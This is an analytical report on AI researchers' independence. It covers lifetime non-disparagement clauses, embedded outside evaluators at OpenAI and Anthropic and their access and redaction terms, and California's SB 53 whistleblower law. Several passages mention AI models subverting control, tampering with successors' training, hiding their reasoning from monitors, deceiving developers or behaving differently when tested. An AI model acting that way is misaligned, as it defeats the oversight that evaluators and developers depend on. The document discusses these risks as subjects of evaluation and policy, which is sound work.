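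Workers who suffer for making a protected disclosure can go to an employment tribunal, which can award uncapped compensation, and the Court of Appeal has extended this protection to former employees. But a tribunal rules only after the harm is done, and the clause can still discourage a researcher who is unsure whether a finding qualifies for protection. One DeepMind employee said, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

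### A promise not to enforce

Google's promise covers more speech than the Act does, because it also covers former employees' opinions. It is also broader than Anthropic's July 2024 promise, in which co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company would not enforce past non-disparagement agreements against people who raised safety concerns.

The assurance offers limited protection because the clause remains in the contract. In England a company usually has six years to sue for breach of contract. A researcher who speaks out in 2026 therefore has to trust whoever runs Google until 2032 not to sue, and the executive who gave the assurance may have left by then.

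The promise has some legal weight. English courts can hold a company to a clear promise not to enforce its rights if someone has relied on the promise and breaking it would be unfair. Former staff who criticised Google after hearing the promise could probably defend themselves this way. However, a company can generally restore its rights for the future by giving reasonable notice, so Google could probably withdraw the protection from people who had not yet spoken out.

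If Google deleted the clause, it would need each person's consent to bring the ban back, so the decision would no longer be Google's alone. This partly supports the permission argument, but Google doesn't appear to have broken its promise, and breaking it would bring back the bad publicity that helped produce it. Google could also remove most of the weakness without a new law through a written contract releasing all current and former staff, much as OpenAI released most of its former employees in 2024.

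Google seems to have little to lose by dropping the lifetime ban. It doesn't need the ban to protect trade secrets, because English law and ordinary confidentiality terms still protect them after an employee leaves. Google also hires new staff without the ban, so it can evidently operate without one. In Google's defence, Spider's Web fairly notes that criticising an employer doesn't make employees impartial, and that they can misjudge a risk or lack context. But Google can answer mistaken critics in public.

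### The competitiveness objection

DeepMind's delay in publishing strategic papers has a better justification than the lifetime clause. Finding a better way to train a model takes many expensive experiments, most of which fail, and a rival who reads the paper can skip the failures. If a company spends $50 million finding a method and a competitor can copy it from the paper for $2 million, the first company pays $48 million more for the same improvement and may get only a few months' lead.

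Google has learned from experience that publishing research can help competitors. Its researchers published the transformer, OpenAI built its GPT models on it, and ChatGPT became a serious competitor to Google. Patents offer limited protection, because a company can rarely see which training methods its rivals use in their data centres.

A legal duty to publish could make the problem worse if it covered only some companies. If only the largest had to publish, smaller rivals could read their papers and reveal nothing in return, whereas companies that all publish learn from each other. The same applies between countries. A British duty might bind DeepMind's London laboratory but not laboratories in California or China, and Google could respond by moving the research abroad. Britain would then lose the jobs and probably the papers. Governments that regard AI as a matter of national power have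 even more reason to worry about losing research to other countries.

The objection has limits. Methods already spread when researchers change employers. Publishing helps a company recruit, as the complaints about ruined careers suggest, and Google's own researchers learn from papers that others publish. A mandate could also allow a delay, as DeepMind's rules do, to give the company time to use a method before others read about it. Publishing would still put the company at some disadvantage, and a general duty to publish new training methods would probably be a mistake.

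Research independence doesn't require such a duty. A finding about harm usually differs from a method that improves a product. A paper could report how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, which users are most at risk, and how the researchers measured this, without explaining how the company trained the model, so rivals would learn little they could copy.

The company might still lose customers, which is also a competitive harm. But a rival that copies a method benefits from work it did not pay for, whereas customers who leave because a product is less safe than they thought are making a better-informed choice. The paper that reportedly compared Gemini's safety with GPT-4's would have caused the second kind of harm, since the damage would have come from the result itself.

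In some research the two are hard to separate:

- Safety methods can become product methods. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI systems from human preferences, partly with safety in mind. The technique later helped make ChatGPT useful enough to sell.
- A paper that explains a fault often suggests the repair, so competitors can fix their own models without paying for the investigation.
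- The harm may come from the training method, as with methods that make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.
- Other scientists may need the withheld details to check the result. If a company removes too much, readers have to take the finding on trust.

A workable rule would require the company to publish the result, the evidence for it and how it was measured, but let the company withhold training details that readers do not need to judge the danger. Someone outside the product team would have to decide doubtful cases, because otherwise the company could classify almost any awkward paper as strategic.

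Even this narrower duty would be unfair if it covered only some companies. A developer that has to publish its models' faults will look worse than one that does not, even if its models are safer. A law could reduce this problem by applying to every large developer that sells in a country, wherever it does its research, but it would not cover companies that sell only in other countries.

### Staff bargaining power

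Voluntary safeguards often last because a company fears losing the people who want them. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (Axios, 2026) reports that top AI researchers are very scarce and that competition for them drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. She describes researchers openly criticising company strategy on social media, and quotes an OpenAI investor as saying that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep them.

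This pressure seems to have had results. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. The company also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. Staff say they helped shift the company towards working with lawmakers, while OpenAI says its positions come from what it sees in its own technology. Curi adds that executives were also responding to a political backlash and to safety incidents, so it is hard to say how much the researchers achieved alone.

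None of these concessions gave researchers a right to publish. Whatever its reasons, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, despite their specialist skills, in the same week that Curi's account appeared. Curi treats the dismissals as a sign that the company will accept only so much dissent.

Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic went differently. Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Several colleagues still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns. Curi calls this "a remarkable show of internal solidarity" and mentions no reprisals against them. Anthropic evidently tolerated some open criticism from its staff, at least when several people spoke together and the public was watching. But Coxon had already given up his job, and his colleagues were endorsing a warning,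 not releasing data or a paper the company wanted to withhold.

At Google, staff have won less when the stakes were higher. More than 600 employees signed an open letter against the company's classified AI deal with the Pentagon, according to Fortune (2026), but Google signed the deal anyway. Alex Turner, then a researcher at DeepMind, lobbied senior colleagues and messaged the chief executive. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he writes that senior management had insisted Google would not give in. By contrast, Google's promise not to enforce the lifetime clause came soon after the protest, and the company gave up very little by making it. Researchers will probably have the least bargaining power when a finding threatens an important product or contract, which is when they most need it.

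Being able to resign also protects some people more than others. A famous specialist in training large models can quit and have several offers within days, an option that junior researchers, contractors and data labelers lack. Social scientists who study a product's effects on its users may find that few rival companies want to hire them. A researcher on a British work visa tied to their employer normally has about 60 days to find another sponsor after losing the job.

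Threatening to resign can do more to protect a researcher's career than their findings. Even a star who leaves cannot take the company's data, so the study ends, and a new employer may have similar rules about publishing.

A union could extend some of this power to less sought-after staff. In May, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted backed a bid for recognition, Fortune reported. On 12 November, that union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the UK body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Google would be legally bound by the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. WIRED put the number of eligible staff at about 1,000, and Steinhorn puts it at 1,200. The union says management ignored staff in earlier talks, while Google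 says it has acted in good faith.

Winning the ballot would not automatically give researchers the right to publish or criticise. Steinhorn reports that the organisers want staff to be able to refuse some projects on ethical grounds, but that DeepMind argues they can negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. British law gives the company a good basis for this argument. When the committee orders an employer to recognise a union, bargaining covers pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to add more. Google would therefore have to consent to any publication right.

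The employees who spoke to Steinhorn want to organise now, before companies claim that automation can replace researchers too.

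## Outside evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let researchers from outside organisations work on their premises as embedded evaluators, who assess the companies' models and safeguards. The companies cannot fire these evaluators or move them to another team, because they work for other organisations. But the companies decide what the evaluators may see, can remove some of what they write, and do not have to invite them back.

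Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. Some of the worst accidents could happen while only the company is using a model, for example if the model tampers with the training of its successor. Safety also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, which nobody can judge by testing the model alone. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo says testing the final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face breach, which began much earlier in development. Apollo was hardly neutral, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, but the breach does support its case.

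### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Sam Altman matched the pledge the same day, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The Hugging Face breach had already alarmed the public, so both companies had reason to show that outsiders were checking their work.

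Anthropic explained the idea six days later in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Evaluators with access comparable to an employee's could observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, speak directly to staff, and report incidents. Accenture, a consulting company, would do some of this work, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluators, although Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better.

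OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors that month. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

The White House agreement of 29 September, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, made outside assessment one of four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

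1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people.

Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord created no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

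The accord requires much less than Amodei and Altman had promised. As Mascellino describes it, the accord sets no level of access, so a company could comply by letting an auditor see far less than an employee does. The difference mattered in November, when OpenAI had two promises it could claim to be keeping.

### What Anthropic has delivered

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face breach. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and SecureBio, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. It said it could not publish everything relevant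 to safety because some information would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see that information and give the public their evidence and conclusions.

METR published its first results under this arrangement on 5 November. In one study, it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It also reviewed the section on this subject in Anthropic's August risk report, using a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR partly disagreed with the company. It accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

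This is good evidence that an embedded evaluator can publish a conclusion its host may not like. The results also worried people in the field and led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Anthropic, however, had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still freely share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

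Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help a rival do the same. But the right to redact is much broader and covers anything that isn't already public, so Anthropic could presumably remove an embarrassing internal fact of no value to a competitor. The main deterrent is METR's right to tell readers that something important is missing.

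That right lets readers know how much they are relying on METR's word for a conclusion, but it doesn't let them check the conclusion. Checking would have been useful in this case, because another expert might have read the evidence differently. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

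### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out a protocol for their work, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

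The protocol gives Transluce access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with their raw written reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. Transluce may ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

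METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that METR will set its own priorities within that run. However, OpenAI selected the run, which limits what METR can investigate. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

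Transluce's staff will work on site with devices and computing power that OpenAI provides, though they may bring some of their own tools and tests. OpenAI must approve each person and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Any company would want such checks before giving outsiders access to its unreleased models, but OpenAI could also use this power to exclude a known critic. In its account of the arrangement, Transluce mentions no way to appeal a rejection outside the company.

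Disputes over access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, and then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. This may be the strongest protection in the agreement, because OpenAI's managers cannot keep a finding from a committee that can halt a model's release. But the committee is part of OpenAI's non-profit parent, and no court, regulator or outside arbitrator has a role in settling disputes.

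Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has the most detailed known rules on talking to employees. OpenAI approves in advance a list of staff the evaluators can talk to. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reports. Apollo can publish information from its discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

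Some check on interviews is reasonable, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of a story. But the rule on unlisted staff makes the evaluators a poor choice for anyone with a complaint. An engineer who thinks a manager is hiding a problem would have to expect OpenAI to learn of the approach before any real conversation took place. Few people would take that lightly after the dismissal of Korbak, who had been METR's contact at OpenAI.

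OpenAI's protocol also covers disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which in other professions stop auditors from going straight to work for a company they have just audited. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to judge it leniently. AI safety is a small field, and people move between its organizations. Korbak and colleagues mention, for example, that Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI.

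Money creates the same problem. Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, has closer commercial ties to OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well be useful, but the public should not count it as an independent check, as METR's or Transluce's work could be.

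### What OpenAI can delay, redact or withhold

Transluce has editorial control of its report, and its terms give OpenAI no general veto over the conclusions. OpenAI does have narrower powers, some of them very important.

| OpenAI's power | How it works | What the evaluator can tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | OpenAI receives Transluce's report before release, and its September principles call for time to fix problems before publication | Transluce's published terms give no number of days |
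| Redact | OpenAI may ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| Withhold results | Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | The existence of the restriction, but not the results |
| Withhold access | OpenAI decides each request for more models, data or documents | What Transluce asked for and what OpenAI refused |
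| Withhold confirmation | OpenAI may decline to attest to what an employee told Apollo | That OpenAI declined, and how this limits Apollo's conclusions |

The agreement calls redactions "requests", but they seem to have some force, because Transluce lists them among the important restrictions on its report and says they could keep it from sharing all its evidence. Apollo's terms add a useful limit by barring OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit is hard to enforce when a fact is both confidential and unflattering.

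The ban on sharing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Apollo's main argument for embedding evaluators was that severe risks can arise long before a model reaches the public. Transluce will see at least one internal-only model, and if it finds something alarming, it can tell only OpenAI and the board committee. OpenAI can defend this by saying that the results would show competitors what an unreleased model can do, but it could still have allowed a delayed or very general warning. Under the present terms, if a company found a model too dangerous to release, the public would not learn what the evaluators found in it.

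### Apollo's pilot

A team of six from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They want to know whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. Apollo will examine four matters:

- whether training gives models an incentive to subvert control;
- whether tests can provoke them into doing so;
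- whether they have done so while OpenAI's staff were using them;
- whether people could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.

OpenAI phrased these as four claims for Apollo to assess, such as "Training did not incentivize subversion." Apollo had proposed a similar design in September in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), with evaluators trying to verify or refute a company's specific safety claims. Apollo warned there that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on real decisions.

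Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on the remaining three subjects. Each will cover Apollo's methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot.

Apollo has already used that right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment. Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, said OpenAI took the job to be about "one part of one model's training." Apollo had already called the terms too weak for a trustworthy embedded evaluation before making this complaint. Meinke describes narrower access than OpenAI's November announcement suggested. The announcement had offered access to selected models and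 training checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. The EconoTimes article includes no direct reply from OpenAI to Meinke, and it is unclear whether OpenAI changed the terms or the two sides had understood them differently.

EconoTimes reported that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, think the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive result. Evidence that training rewards subversion in the part Apollo can see would disprove OpenAI's first claim, but finding none would leave the claim open, because other parts of training could still reward it. For example, if two of ten training stages reward subversion, an evaluator who sees one stage picked at random has an 80% chance of missing the problem.

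The third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, is even harder to confirm from a small sample, since one incident anywhere in the company would make it false. A small sample is less of a problem for the fourth claim, because Apollo could deliberately produce subversive reasoning and see whether OpenAI's monitors flag it, although the result would apply only to the models Apollo tested.

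Narrow access therefore also hurts OpenAI, because Apollo cannot credibly clear a company whose training it has mostly not seen. OpenAI may be able to say that evaluators found no problem, but Apollo can say publicly how little that proves.

### How the terms have changed since 2025

Companies used to have more control over outside evaluators' reports. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with the organisations that tested its models before release. The testers could use their work for research and academic publication, but only after OpenAI had approved the text in writing. The contracts treated anything a tester discovered by using an unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI said it had reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo's report on o1 for confidentiality and factual accuracy before publication.

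One extract even made the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator bound by it would have needed permission to tell readers what conditions they worked under. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the extracts itself.

Anthropic had similar powers until recently. METR (2026) disclosed on 1 September that Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its Claude Mythos 5.1 assessment, and that METR then approved the summary. METR worked partly from a questionnaire and from test scores that Anthropic supplied, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. A second review, published in October, also used the older terms, and Anthropic could veto its publication or redact any part of it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

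| Work | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|
| Testing under OpenAI's contracts, as published in November 2025 | Written approval of the whole text |
| METR's summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version |
| METR's misalignment review of Anthropic, October 2026 | Veto and redaction |
| METR's embedded work at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information, which METR may disclose |
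| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Requests for redaction, which Transluce may disclose if they affect its conclusions; no results on internal-only models |

The newer terms are clearly better on paper, but a company's formal powers don't reliably predict how much it will remove. Anthropic made no redactions to the October review, although it could have blocked the entire review. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed only minor wording and some methodology after hearing from the company, and none of their conclusions. About two weeks later, Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence, even though its powers were weaker. This is probably because METR had much more to reveal. It had read only a company report for the October review, but had seen extensive internal data in November. Evaluators with deeper access learn more that the company will want to keep secret, so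 a right to see everything is less useful to the public without some limit on redaction.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

The pilots fall short of "employee-like access" by any ordinary reading. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable". Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots." Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He finds the claim about the accord plausible but thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from Altman's stronger promise.

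OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get company statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

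The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin carefully, and outsiders with broad access could leak model designs and weights, as OpenAI fears. But Anthropic also had no standards to follow, as it said in September, and it still gave METR's team access much closer to what both companies had promised. Wider access was therefore possible, although it is too early to know whether it will cause security problems.

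Still, OpenAI has let in capable outsiders who can publish criticism of it. Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad of this, since "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything." A year earlier, OpenAI's contracts barred evaluators from publishing anything without its written approval. The change counts in favour of voluntary safeguards, because two rival companies changed their practice within months, faster than most legislatures could have acted. But both companies were under pressure from a frightened public and from each other's pledges. It is hard to say how much of the new access would last if the public became less worried.

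### When the agreements end

Transluce's six weeks will end by about mid-January 2027, and Apollo's four months will end a few months into the year. OpenAI and Transluce both intend to follow up in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and broader access, but have not settled the details. OpenAI could probably drop that plan without breaching a contract.

A protection with a fixed term is unusually easy to withdraw. A company that no longer wants its evaluators can let the agreement expire or offer to renew it on worse terms, whereas people may notice and criticise the company if it abolishes a policy. The White House accord would still call for some outside auditor, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers separately provides for outside evaluation, but neither gives Apollo or Transluce a right to return to OpenAI.

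Anthropic promised permanent access, which would make ending it more embarrassing. But it didn't specify who must get that access, so it could keep its word by replacing a critical evaluator with a more agreeable one. It already pays Accenture to do similar work. With independent funding, evaluators wouldn't need to please the company for money, but they would still need its consent to get in.

This gives evaluators a reason to be cautious even while their agreements last. An organisation that publishes a damaging report may want access again a few months later. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic suggests that a respected evaluator can resist that pressure, and Anthropic would look bad if it turned METR away now. A smaller group with fewer offers from other companies would take a bigger risk by disagreeing publicly.

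The right to disclose limits also helps here, provided it continues after the work ends. Evaluators could then tell the public that they had asked to return and the company had refused. But they would no longer see new models or training runs, and their earlier findings would soon be out of date.

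## California's frontier AI law and the protection of staff who report danger

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), gives some AI company staff the right to report certain dangers to the state's attorney general and bars their employers from forbidding or punishing such reports. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Unlike embedded evaluators' access, this right does not require a company's consent, and no company can withdraw it. But the right covers few people and few subjects, and it does not allow anyone to publish their concerns.

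### Which companies and staff the law covers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train general-purpose models using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

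The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A single incident must be foreseeably capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The AI model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
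- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The special protection for whistleblowers covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include catastrophic harm, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards in a way that increases the risk of catastrophe. A researcher who tests whether models can help with bioweapons clearly qualifies, but an economist or a bias specialist probably doesn't. An engineer who comes across a danger outside their own job would have to argue that they qualify. The law leaves out contractors and does not mention former employees.

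California's general whistleblower law, which covers every industry, still protects other employees who report illegal conduct, including violations of SB 53. They have less protection if they report something dangerous but legal.

### What staff may report, and to whom

Covered employees may report that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't have to be right.

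The law protects reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, outside safety groups or California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that the office receives companies' own incident reports and runs a portal where any member of the public can report an incident confidentially. A cautious employee would still do better to write to the attorney general than to use the portal.

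Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who made a report every month on the investigation and any action taken, but the law does not require them to fix the problem. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except for anyone the report accuses. This gives staff part of what the Right to Warn signatories requested in 2024, but they also wanted a way to report to an independent organisation.

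### The ban on reprisal

A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for making a protected report, or use a contract or policy to prevent one. The ban covers any company rule, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) notes, so a non-disclosure agreement or publication review policy cannot stop a researcher from writing to the attorney general. Companies must tell covered staff about these rights by displaying a notice at work or by writing to them every year.

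Employees who suffer reprisals can sue, and the rules of evidence favour them. If a company dismisses a researcher a month after she reports a danger, and says she mishandled files, she has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. If she does, the company must prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

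A judge can grant temporary relief before the trial if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider whether the dismissal would discourage other staff from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. Early relief is useful because a researcher who wins two years later may have lost the chance to finish the work. The court can also make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees.

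The state can separately seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. The penalties cover missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and departures from a company's own safety framework. They do not cover retaliation, so an employee may have to sue over it personally.

### How a company's promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover, among other things, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. Each company sets its own standards. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California's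 AI safety law with latest model releases*. The law then requires the company to follow the framework it publishes.

The law combines a voluntary safeguard with a mandate. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy risked embarrassment, but now it also risks a lawsuit by the attorney general, who alone can seek the law's penalties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while the government checks their claims.

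It also widens what staff can report. Suppose a company promises in its framework that a second team will check every dangerous-capability test, and managers skip the check to meet a release date. A covered employee can report the skipped check to the attorney general without showing that anyone was in danger, because breaking the framework violates the law. If a company promised in its framework that safety researchers could share certain findings with outside assessors, the state could probably enforce that promise too.

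Companies can limit the risk by promising less. A framework that commits a company to "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than one that specifies the tests. A company can also replace a promise in its framework with a weaker one, provided that it publishes any material change within 30 days and gives a justification.

The law limits this freedom by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that publicly called a model safe when it had test results showing otherwise could face a penalty, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Staff who knew about the results could report them.

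Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, but not to avoid embarrassment. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The attorney general could later ask for that version, so giving a false reason for a redaction is riskier than it would be under a private agreement with an evaluator.

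### Reporting a danger and publishing research

SB 53 gives staff a right to report but not a right to publish. A report goes to an authority that may be able to act on it, while publication lets other scientists test a finding and lets customers and the public use it. Much of what staff report stays secret because California exempts the reports from its public records law, although the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

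Three invented cases show where the protection ends.

**A researcher reports a catastrophic risk to the state.** She tests models for biological risks and finds that an unreleased one gives expert help with making a pathogen. Her managers plan to let hundreds of staff use it without safeguards, so she sends the results to the attorney general. SB 53 protects her because assessing such risks is her job, she has reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe, and the attorney general is a permitted recipient. She remains protected even if a later investigation finds that the model's instructions would not have worked, but she would lose that protection if she sent the same results to a newspaper.

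Suppose a researcher finds that a model used in hiring gives lower scores to applicants with African names, and he posts a paper about it online after the company refuses permission. SB 53 does not protect him. He probably isn't a covered employee, bias in hiring is not a catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not protect public posting, even about bioweapons. If he reasonably believed the model broke discrimination law, he could report it to a government agency under the general whistleblower law, but that would not entitle him to publish the paper.

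Suppose a researcher believes that a model has learned to hide its reasoning, and she gives training records to a nonprofit that assesses the company. SB 53 does not protect this disclosure, however serious the danger, because a private evaluator is neither a public authority nor one of her managers. She could send the same records to the attorney general. If the company had promised the evaluator those records in its published framework, she could also report the broken promise, but the law still wouldn't protect her if she gave the evaluator the records herself.

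The third case resembles part of the dispute over OpenAI's October dismissals, in which contact with outside safety groups was an issue. It is also the most important gap for research independence, because the attorney general's office employs mainly lawyers and investigators, who may need months to understand a technical finding that a specialist evaluator would understand in a day.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the list of recipients short. A public authority can protect secret information and has no commercial use for it, while a right to send records to any group that calls itself an evaluator would be easy to abuse. A law could address that risk by protecting disclosures to evaluators only if the state had approved their security, but SB 53 has no such provision.

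### What legislators removed from the bill

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for recommendations. Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature (2025).

A September 2025 analysis by the California Legislature lists the late amendments. Several directly affect staff or the evidence they might report.

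| Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|
| Independent audits from 2030 | No audits |
| Whistleblower protection included contractors | Employees only |
| Penalties of up to $10 million | Up to $1 million |
| "Large" developers began at $100 million in revenue | $500 million |
| Some incidents counted before they caused harm | Several kinds count only if harm results |
| Public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models | Confidential summaries to the state |

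According to the California State Assembly, the audits would have checked every year whether companies followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Without them, the state depends much more on employees to report when a company departs from its framework. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the amendments for also narrowing which employees qualify for protection, which leaves fewer people who can safely make those reports.

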